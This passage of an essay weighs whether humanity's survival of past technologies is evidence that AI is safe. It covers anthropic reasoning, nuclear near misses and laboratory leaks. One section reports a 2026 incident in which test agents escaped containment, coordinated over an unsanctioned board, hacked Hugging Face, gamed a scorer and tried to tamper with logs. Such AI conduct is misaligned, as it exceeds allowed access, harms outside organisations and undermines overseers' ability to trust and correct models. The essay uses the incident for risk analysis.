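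If Thomas is right, the two earlier attempts to put an upper limit on natural risks need no special correction for survival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall had worried that our species' age would be no evidence about the risk if science always took 200,000 years to develop.

Thomas objects that they took for granted that humans had survived long enough to develop science, and then asked what more they could learn from our age. In the extreme case our age adds nothing, but only because all the evidence is in the part they took for granted. The probability of everything we know is

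P(lasting until now) × P(having science by now, if we have lasted)

The risk of extinction affects only the first factor. The chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million if the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000, and 99.8 percent if it is 1 in 100 million. Multiplying both by the same chance of having science leaves the comparison between the two hypotheses unchanged, whether science takes a thousand years or exactly 200,000. This changes little in practice, because Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors had already judged the bias to be small.

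Whether survival counts as evidence matters more for Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate. From the date of Earth's formation, they infer with 95 percent confidence that events like vacuum decay are more than 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas would instead count the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang in which no such event has reached us. (He calls this the age of the Earth, a slip that doesn't affect the calculation.) If the average gap were 4.5 billion years, the chance of going 13.7 billion years without such an event would be about 5 percent. His bound is therefore 4.5 billion years, almost twice as strict as theirs, and he doesn't need to model when planets formed.

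### A blue sky and two guns

Toby Crisford had made much the same argument before Thomas. In one of his examples, a catastrophe can't kill anyone but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would produce. They shouldn't raise their estimates to correct for this, as the selection argument implies, because a blue sky also suggests that catastrophes are rare, which exactly offsets the bias in the record. Jacob can ignore his dog for the same reason. If the anthropic shadow is real, it must depend on something special about not existing.

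In Crisford's other example, a man picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. He plays a round of Russian roulette and survives. Crisford thinks the man should be 99.9 percent sure that he has the safer gun. Someone who thinks survival can't be evidence would still put the odds at fifty-fifty, and so would swap guns for a trivial reward.

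If the man has to play a second round, it matters a great deal whether he keeps his gun or swaps. Someone who always keeps the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, since his survival depends almost entirely on which gun he picked. Someone who always swaps is certain to face the dangerous gun once, so his chance is about 1 in 1,000. An onlooker betting on which player will survive would choose the one who keeps his gun.

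Commenting on Crisford's argument, Jonas Moss at first defended the other view. He wrote that we can never find ourselves in a world where we don't exist, so we have to treat our existence as given. He compared us to someone outside the universe whose guide shows them only worlds with blue skies. That person learns nothing from seeing a blue sky, because the guide would have kept looking until they found one.

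The comparison works if something is certain to produce an observer. Crisford replied that an observer needn't be guaranteed, especially if there is only one world, and he used the swapping example to show a drawback of Moss's rule. Moss came to agree that it was incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning from the past but not when planning for the future. He marked his original comment as no longer endorsed, but said he still felt uncomfortable pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

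In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Will Howard described a game in which a player draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and loses on drawing a red ball. After many rounds, survivors must either draw once more or accept a fixed 10 percent chance of losing. Howard argued that they should distrust their run of green balls, because only players who have had such a run get to make the choice.

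We can check this by giving 1,000 players jars with 1 percent red balls and another 1,000 players jars with 20 percent. After 20 rounds, about 818 of the players with the safer jars remain, but only about 12 of the others. If all 830 draw again, about 11 will lose, compared with about 83 if they all accept the fixed risk instead. The remaining players with dangerous jars are badly misled, but there are very few of them. Howard had been picturing a jar that he already knew to be dangerous. After simulating the game, he withdrew the objection.

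### The Cold War under two rules

These examples leave out how to reason about being one observer among many, which philosophers disagree about. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in one's reference class (here, the group of observers one might have been). Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

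Suppose a fair coin toss creates one person if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, and you wake up as one of them. Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely, while under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people you could be.

Both rules have strange consequences. SIA seems to let a philosopher settle a dispute in cosmology without any astronomical observations, by favouring whichever theory implies more observers. SSA leads to the doomsday argument. If the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, someone who knows that she is among the first 200 billion should, other things being equal, favour the smaller total by 1,000 to 1.

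Jessica Taylor applied both rules to the Cold War, at first expecting SSA to support the anthropic shadow. In her example, the chance that a cold war would cause human extinction is either 99 percent or 10 percent. A cold war may or may not happen, which gives four equally likely kinds of world. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live afterwards unless humanity has gone extinct.

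| Probability of living in a high-risk world | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning anything about the date or a cold war | 50% | 43.6% |
| After learning that one was born after a cold war | 1.1% | 1.1% |

SIA starts lower because high-risk worlds have fewer people on average. But both rules end with odds of 90 to 1 for the lower risk, which is the ratio of the two chances of survival, 90 percent and 1 percent. They agree because every world that is still possible has exactly two billion people. The 90 to 1 comes from Taylor's invented figures, so it is not evidence of how dangerous the real Cold War was. If the two risks had been 10 percent and 1 percent, survival would have favoured the lower one by only 1.1 to 1.

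The rules can still disagree when more people might live in the future. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, the economist Philip Trammell considered a case where the chance of a fatal eruption at the end of each year is either one half or one tenth, with equal probability. If the world can last at most two years, a person alive in the second year should assign the higher risk a 36 percent probability under either rule. If it can last three, the probability is 40 percent under SSA and still 36 percent under SIA. The difference comes from the doomsday argument. Under SSA, a person is less likely to be alive as early as the second year if many people will live later, which raises the probability of the higher risk.

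Both figures are below the starting 50 percent. Trammell says that to stay at 50 percent, someone would have to choose a date first and then choose among the worlds where anyone is alive on that date. He doubts that anyone defends this as a general rule.

### Many planets

Such a rule does produce the anthropic shadow if the universe contains many inhabited planets. Suppose Taylor's example has 100 of them, each with a cold war. The hypotheses that every planet faces the 99 percent risk and that every planet faces the 10 percent risk each start at 50 percent. About one planet will survive in the dangerous universe and about 90 in the safer one, so there will be survivors in either. How much a survivor learns depends on the rule.

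| Rule | Probability of the dangerous universe, for someone born after the cold war |
|---|---|
| SIA | 1.1% |
| SSA, counting everyone who ever lives | 2.0% |
| SSA, counting only people born after a cold war | 50% |

If the reference class contains only people born after a cold war, everyone in it will find that their civilization survived, whether their universe is safe or dangerous. Survival is therefore no evidence of safety for them.

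This result requires both a large universe and planets that all share the same unknown risk. If half of the planets were dangerous and half were safer, a random survivor would be 90 times as likely to live on a safer one as on a dangerous one, and could learn something from surviving even with the narrow class. The class must also exclude everyone who lived before the danger, which is hard to justify. Crisford asks how we would pick out the aliens who have reached the same point in history as us. We might count those who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after their ancestors began to speak. Bostrom, who helped to name the shadow, has argued that such reasoning deserves trust only if its conclusions don't depend much on the choice of reference class.

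Other planets have little effect when the reference class is broader. Lukas Finnveden added a second planet to Trammell's two-year case and counted everyone on both. Under SSA, the probability of the higher risk was then 38.5 percent instead of 36. He concluded that anthropic shadows of any significant size are probably not real, because they depend on an unreasonably narrow reference class.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give a more principled reason to reject the narrow class. They propose a rule that combines the probability that a particular person exists with the probability of being that person among all those who exist. They find that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. For example, a Welsh woman who wants to know what share of British people are Welsh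 must think of herself as a random British person, because she can't learn anything about the share from being Welsh if she thinks of herself as a random Welsh person. Similarly, someone who asks what share of civilizations survive a danger shouldn't use a class of only survivors.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a harder question about Thomas's argument. Most planets can't support life, often because they are too close to their star or too far from it. We aren't surprised to find ourselves on one that can, since no one could live on the others to wonder about it. If selection explains why our planet has a suitable climate, why can't it also explain why we have had no fatal catastrophes?

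Trammell answered that the two cases point the same way. We can infer from our long survival that this planet is hospitable, both in its climate and in how rarely it has eruptions that would kill everyone, but not that other planets are. Alexander ended up with a middle position, that the shadow might hold if there are many planets and we accept an odd reference class.

Crisford replies that selection explains our good fortune only because there are many planets. If the Earth were the only one, its suitability for life would be surprising. Cosmologists face the same issue on a larger scale. Several physical constants seem to have values that only just allow life, and some people take this as evidence for many universes with different constants. They can't also say that our existence is never surprising, because then it wouldn't need other universes to explain it.

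The comparison does show where the selection argument is most plausible. Brewer and colleagues consider a universe with a million planets, each of which has some chance x of producing observers. The probability that at least one planet does so is

1 − (1 − x)^1,000,000

This is almost 100 percent whether x is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and about 0.1 percent if x is one in a billion. So our existence is good evidence that x isn't far below one in a million, but very little evidence about how far above that it might be. Even if frequent asteroid impacts kept most planets from ever having observers, observers would still evolve somewhere. Under SIA, our existence would still be evidence that impacts are rare, and Thomas would reach the same conclusion by his principle about chances. Someone who uses SSA, or the rule in Brewer's paper, could disagree with him here without choosing a narrow reference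 class.

Technology is different because it always has inventors, who were alive before it existed. However dangerous nuclear weapons were, billions of people lived before 1945, and if the reference class includes them, being alive afterwards is informative. To deny this, a defender of the anthropic shadow has to exclude those earlier people on every planet and also assume that many planets share the same unknown risk. The argument therefore needs much more than the fact that only survivors can study the past. The critics have the stronger argument about technology, so we should count survival as evidence of safety.

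### How much survival counts

It may not be much evidence. Suppose that we are choosing between two equally likely hypotheses about extinction-capable technologies, meaning those with a real chance of ending the human species. On one, each has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. On the other, the chance is 0.1 percent. People survive three of them with a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, on the higher risk and 0.999³, or 99.7 percent, on the lower. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the higher risk falls to

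0.729 / (0.729 + 0.997) = 42 percent

| Extinction-capable technologies survived | Probability of the 10% hypothesis | Average risk from the next one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 42% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 7.6% | 0.85% |

If survival counted for nothing, every row would stay at 50 percent, with an average risk of 5.1 percent.

If humanity had survived 24 technologies capable of causing extinction, the dispute over the anthropic shadow would matter a great deal. Critics of the idea would put the risk from the next one at 0.85 percent, and supporters would put it at about six times that. With three, the estimates are 4.3 and 5.1 percent, and hardly any decision about AI would depend on the difference. Humanity would have to survive 29 such technologies before the probability of the higher risk fell below 5 percent, and even then the result would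 apply to AI only if AI belonged to the same group.

Printing, electricity and the telephone don't count towards these totals, because none of them could have killed everyone. How much reassurance we can take from history therefore depends more on how many technologies could have caused extinction than on the dispute about the shadow.

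## What do nuclear weapons, laboratory accidents and near misses show?

Nuclear weapons and laboratory germs are the technologies most often said to have been capable of ending the human species. Two cases without an extinction prove very little. But both technologies have produced some smaller disasters, as well as near misses, which are events that could have caused a catastrophe but didn't. Nobody would survive an extinction to study it, but people can study these events through witnesses and documents.

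Near misses are useful because a catastrophe usually takes several steps. For a nuclear war to kill everyone, a crisis or false alarm must occur, someone must fire a weapon, the fighting must grow into a full-scale war, and its effects must reach people everywhere. The chance of extinction is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the ones before it. Historians can look for examples of the early steps, but the last one has to be studied through physics and biology.

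### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove nuclear missiles from the island. Four Soviet submarines were heading there, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, which didn't know about the torpedoes, dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to make submarines surface. The submarine crews feared the charges were real weapons.

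On October 27, destroyers did this to the submarine B-59. Vadim Orlov, who ran its radio intercept unit, recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, calmed him down, and B-59 surfaced. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders don't believe Savitsky gave such an order.

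In another version, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. In his only public account, given in 1997 and published in English by the National Security Archive (2022), Arkhipov said that American planes flew 20 or 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and cannon firing, and that Savitsky was blinded and couldn't understand what was happening. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said that Savitsky thought war had started, called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, and tried to go below. A signals officer was blocking the stairway, and Arkhipov, who saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, called Savitsky back. According to The Spectator, the historian Serhii Plokhy says the signaller had got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight.

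Nobody passed the order on to the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov didn't witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in 1997 he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and spoke only of what a captain might have done. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Sergey Radchenko calls the evidence contradictory oral history and agrees with a colleague that the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

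Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, since several of his crew later said so, but a launch would have required more than his shout. On another submarine, B-130, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedoes, and a security officer told him that he couldn't arm the nuclear one without permission from headquarters. Orlov thought that exhausted men were more likely to set off a weapon by accident than on purpose.

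### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and its relations with the Soviet Union were very tense (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Satellites reported one American missile on its way, then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov expected a real attack to involve hundreds, and radar showed nothing, so he told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

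Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, although people often credit him with saving the world. Officers at three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm before anyone decided what to do. Soviet commanders also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own soil before firing. At most, a satellite warning would have led them to send a preliminary command that made retaliation possible.

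Petrov made the right decision without knowing what would happen if he reported an attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if someone had told them an attack was under way and given them a couple of minutes to decide. What we know of Soviet plans makes this unlikely, though frightened leaders might not have followed them.

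### The yearly chance of nuclear war

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer better known for cryptography, estimated the likelihood of a full-scale nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He divided the path to war into four steps.

| Step | Hellman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Something happens that could lead to such a crisis | 6% a year (three times in 50 years) |
| It does lead to one | 1 in 3 |
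| Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis | 10% to 50% |
| The war becomes full-scale | 10% to 50% |

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.02 percent a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.5 percent. Over a century, those rates give a chance of 2 to 39 percent.

Hellman based the first figure on a count, though a very small one. The last two are judgments, and someone who believes Orlov's story will choose a higher number for the third step than Radchenko would. The estimate also leaves out other ways a war could start, such as a false alarm outside a crisis. But Radchenko points out that Washington and Moscow now have a hotline and much better control of their weapons than in 1962, so the danger may be lower now than the past suggests.

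Decades without nuclear war do little to narrow Hellman's range of risk estimates. The chance of 81 years without such a war is 98 percent at his low estimate and 67 percent at his high one, so the evidence favors the low estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people with blast, fire and radiation, but it would probably have to cause a nuclear winter to threaten the whole species. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and more than five billion people died within two years. Australia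 and New Zealand fared much better than most of the northern hemisphere.

Researchers disagree about the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and two colleagues replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the field in 2025 and found large gaps in the evidence, including on how much material would burn and how much soot it would produce.

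Even the worst case would probably leave survivors. In 2012 Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had helped to model the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot, put the chance that this much soot would kill every human at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the higher of these by Hellman's highest figure for war gives a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 2 million. Oman was giving a personal judgment, and he could be badly wrong. If the true chance were 100 times higher, the yearly risk would be 1 in 20,000.

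These figures are far below the extinction risks of 10 and 99 percent in Jessica Taylor's Cold War calculation. A nuclear war could be the worst event in human history and still be very unlikely to end the species. Nuclear weapons therefore hardly count as an extinction-capable technology, and having survived them is weak evidence that people would survive a technology that could kill everyone.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

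The physicists who built the first bomb had to consider a more direct way to cause extinction. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that fusion released enough heat, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody had ever exploded a nuclear bomb, so there was no track record to consult. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. Bethe concluded that the atmosphere couldn't ignite.

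Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the first test. As Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains, they compared how fast the air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Fusion would heat the nuclei, which would pass some of their energy to electrons. The hot electrons would give off X-rays, which would carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

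Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as treating every collision between two nuclei as a reaction. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an exploding fission bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that reaching such a temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would raise the safety factor.

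The factor of 1.6 was the margin under the worst assumptions at an unattainable temperature, and the margin was far larger at temperatures that a real bomb could reach. The larger margin matters because bomb designers could be wrong by more than a factor of 1.6. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, or 2.5 times as much, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Despite the margin, Konopinski and his colleagues had wanted more work on the subject, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood did a more thorough calculation and ruled out a runaway reaction in either the air or the oceans.

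Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. He is probably right, because the physicists had calculated a margin, and they would have had to estimate how likely they were to have missed something to turn it into a probability.

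### The influenza of 1977

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It infected mostly people under about 26, because this type of influenza had disappeared in 1957 and older people were still immune. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. Its genes were nearly identical to those of strains from around 1950. A virus that had circulated for those 27 years would have mutated much more, so this one had almost certainly spent most of that time in a freezer.

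How the virus got out is less certain, and no published document settles the question. Many scientists suspected a laboratory accident. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied it, and the World Health Organization accepted in 1978 that an accident was unlikely. In 2015 Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued that a vaccine trial was the more likely source. The American swine flu scare of 1976 had made people fear a pandemic, which gave researchers a reason to work on H1N1 vaccines. The virologist Peter Palese reported hearing from a leading Chinese colleague that the outbreak followed a trial in which several thousand military recruits received live virus.

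Knowing whether the virus came from a laboratory leak or a vaccine trial would help regulators, since better laboratory seals don't prevent a careless vaccine trial. In either case, people probably started a pandemic with a virus from a laboratory freezer, and nobody could contain it. The death toll was limited largely because this strain was mild and many people were already immune.

### Smallpox in Birmingham

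In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker caught the disease in England. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham and worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died on September 11. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, had killed himself a few days earlier.

An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct to a room that Parker used. When safety inspectors prosecuted the university, its lawyers challenged this conclusion and the court acquitted the university, so nobody knows for certain how the virus reached her. Investigators also learned that another photographer in the same building had caught a mild form of smallpox in 1966, which nobody had traced to the laboratory at the time.

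Health officials vaccinated hundreds of Parker's contacts. Only her mother caught smallpox, and she recovered. Governments then agreed to keep the virus in just two places, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

Officials could stop the smallpox outbreak in Birmingham because the disease has a recognizable rash and usually spreads through close contact, and because the vaccine can work even after exposure. The influenza of 1977 was in many countries before anyone knew where it had come from. Someone who judged laboratory safety by the Birmingham death toll would badly underestimate the harm a similar leak of another virus could do.

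### Danger or good safeguards?

People often draw opposite conclusions from the same near misses. Some think the world has repeatedly come within one person's decision of disaster, while others notice that something prevented the disaster every time.

We can't work out the risk of nuclear war just by counting near misses. Suppose there have been 40 near misses in 81 years and no nuclear war. If each had a 10 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all 40 would be only 1.5 percent, so the risk from each was probably lower than 10 percent. But if each had a 1 percent chance, we would get through them all 67 percent of the time. The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 7.5 percent per near miss, or 3.7 percent a year.

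Now suppose historians find 40 more near misses in an archive. The upper bound on the risk from each near miss falls by half, but near misses are now known to be twice as common, so the yearly bound is still 3.7 percent. A longer list of near misses is therefore not in itself a reason to be more or less alarmed.

We learn more from a near miss by asking what could still have prevented disaster after the first safeguards failed. If three officers each wrongly believe 1 in 10 false alarms, and their mistakes are independent, a false alarm will fool all three 1 time in 1,000. If they all rely on the same faulty computer, the chance could be close to 1 in 10. Petrov's superiors could check his satellite warning against radar, a separate source of information. Savitsky had Arkhipov beside him on B-59, but Arkhipov was the brigade's only chief of staff, and the other three submarines sailed without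 him. So the 1983 alarm is better evidence of working safeguards than the B-59 incident, where much depended on who happened to be aboard.

Investigators would also need to know how often each safeguard works when tested, and how many near misses never become public. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. Aviation has much better data, partly because NASA has collected confidential reports of close calls from American pilots since 1976. It also matters whether anyone fixes the fault. If somebody had traced the 1966 smallpox case to the laboratory in Birmingham, Parker might have lived.

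### The Hugging Face break-in

AI has now had a serious near miss. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They had weaker safeguards than usual and were supposed to have no internet access. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the agents communicated through unauthorized channels, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

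OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days working out how to make the automatic scorer accept it and tried to tamper with logs.

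Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score. The known harm was unauthorized access to computers at OpenAI, Hugging Face and some other organizations. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

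This could be read as a sign of good safeguards because OpenAI (2026) maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the attack. That may be true, but it is the company's own assessment, and those guardrails were not protecting Hugging Face in July. The protections OpenAI did have in place failed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on July 20.

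OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared in the company's research environment in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Cutter had similarly thrown away contaminated batches of polio vaccine without asking why the process kept failing. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it could be the last one we get. The evidence so far favours the alarming reading of this incident.

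The incident is evidence about only some of the steps that would lead to extinction. It shows that AI agents can work together against their developer's instructions, escape from a system meant to contain them, and go unnoticed for days, but not that they could kill everyone or would try to. If the attack persuades someone that developers are more likely to lose control of a very powerful AI, she should also raise her estimate of the chance of extinction. But she has learned almost nothing about whether everyone would die after developers lost control.

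More data could show how close the attack came to something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organization where Wijk and Cotra work, thinks investigators should be able to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The first investigation was much narrower. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the two months when the company could have noticed the problem and fixed it.

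## Does AI resemble these technologies in the ways that matter?

The second premise of the track-record argument is that AI resembles earlier technologies in whatever made them turn out well. To test this premise, we need a way to tell which similarities and differences matter. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked out their own methods, which no printing press or generator has done. Whether this difference matters depends on why the earlier technologies turned out well.

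### How to judge an analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse developed such a test in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples compares a gas to a collection of billiard balls. She called the features that molecules and billiard balls share, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy, and those they don't share, such as the balls' colours, the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features that nobody has checked yet, and predicting something about gases from billiard balls means guessing that one of these is shared.

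An analogy can be a poor basis for prediction even when it rests on many shared features. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and get their light from it. Those similarities are real, but they aren't enough for life. Venus has both, and its surface is hot enough to melt lead. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally linked to the one we want to predict, and that the known differences not include anything essential to that link.

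A similarity between AI and electricity supports the track-record argument only if it helped cause electricity's good outcome. It may also support one conclusion about AI but not another. For example, both technologies are useful in almost every industry. This is one reason electricity made people richer, so it is some evidence that AI will too. But wide usefulness isn't what stopped electricity from killing everyone, so it isn't evidence that AI won't.

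*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, concedes that two centuries of good results would be much less reassuring if AI were unlike anything before it. It then argues that AI has evolved gradually, from binary computing in the 1930s, the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s and machine learning in the 1950s. It attributes the success of recent systems to internet data, faster processors and cheap storage rather than to any fundamental breakthrough. ITIF doubts that AI will match even electricity, and expects people to manage its risks as they managed earlier ones, with evolving rules and practices.

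The history is mostly right, although it omits the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. But a gradual origin didn't make earlier technologies safe, and it is weak evidence of how much harm a technology's failures can do. Nerve gas, for example, grew out of work on insecticides, during which the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun in 1936.

Differences between AI and past technologies have to pass the same test. *No fear of the future* (Sharma, 2026, in Business Standard) argues that AI is unusual because it threatens white-collar and creative workers, and because its builders are the people most worried about it. The threat to these workers is relevant to forecasts about jobs but has no obvious connection with extinction. The builders' worry is evidence of danger, since they have inside knowledge, but it isn't a cause of danger. It is also less unusual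 than Sharma suggests. He says Edison didn't sell electricity with such warnings, but Edison did warn the public that the alternating current his competitors sold could kill them.

The economist Amar Bhidé (2024) thinks AI is more like telephones and vaccines than nuclear weapons, because transformative technologies develop slowly through the work of huge numbers of people, with nobody in charge. If AI also develops this way, many people will have time to notice problems before they become disasters.

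### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this kind of argument in much more detail. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so won't take drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

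Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies build them into applications. People and firms then adopt the applications, and organizations and laws gradually change to make good use of them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example from software: a language model is a method, a code editor built on it is an application, and people who use the editor to make simple programs for themselves are early adopters.

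Different things limit the speed of each stage. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people. A system can also do well in tests but poorly in use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

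Adoption takes time even when the product works. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, as those of the dynamo did. They cite Paul David's study of the dynamo to show that firms have to reorganize before they gain much from a new technology.

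Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable AI systems from gaining power over the world than concentrate on matching the systems' goals to human goals. Many people who fear AI concentrate on goals because they assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain that power. Engineers already know many ways to limit a system's power. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that shut it down when it crosses a limit.

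This would be easier if AI never became much more capable than people who use AI as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay predicts that it won't in most real-world tasks, including forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion now looks less likely to hold. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it does suggest that trained humans are further from the limit of persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

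"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing something its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. However, a speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and the astronomers knew which measurements they needed, whereas nobody has an equally decisive test for an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

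### Later clarifications and the main replies

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI improves quickly, because the obstacles lie mostly outside the technology. Some readers had taken their earlier essay to predict that AI would stop improving. They add that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so someone can accept one and reject the other.

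Slow adoption supports a forecast that AI will change the economy at a pace people can handle. It lowers the chance of extinction only if the danger also has to wait for adoption, and some dangers don't. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without the slow work of changing an organization. Their remedy is resilience, meaning stronger defences throughout society. For example, when the internet let damaging programs spread by themselves, companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that hospitals, schools and power grids are still badly defended and that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default.

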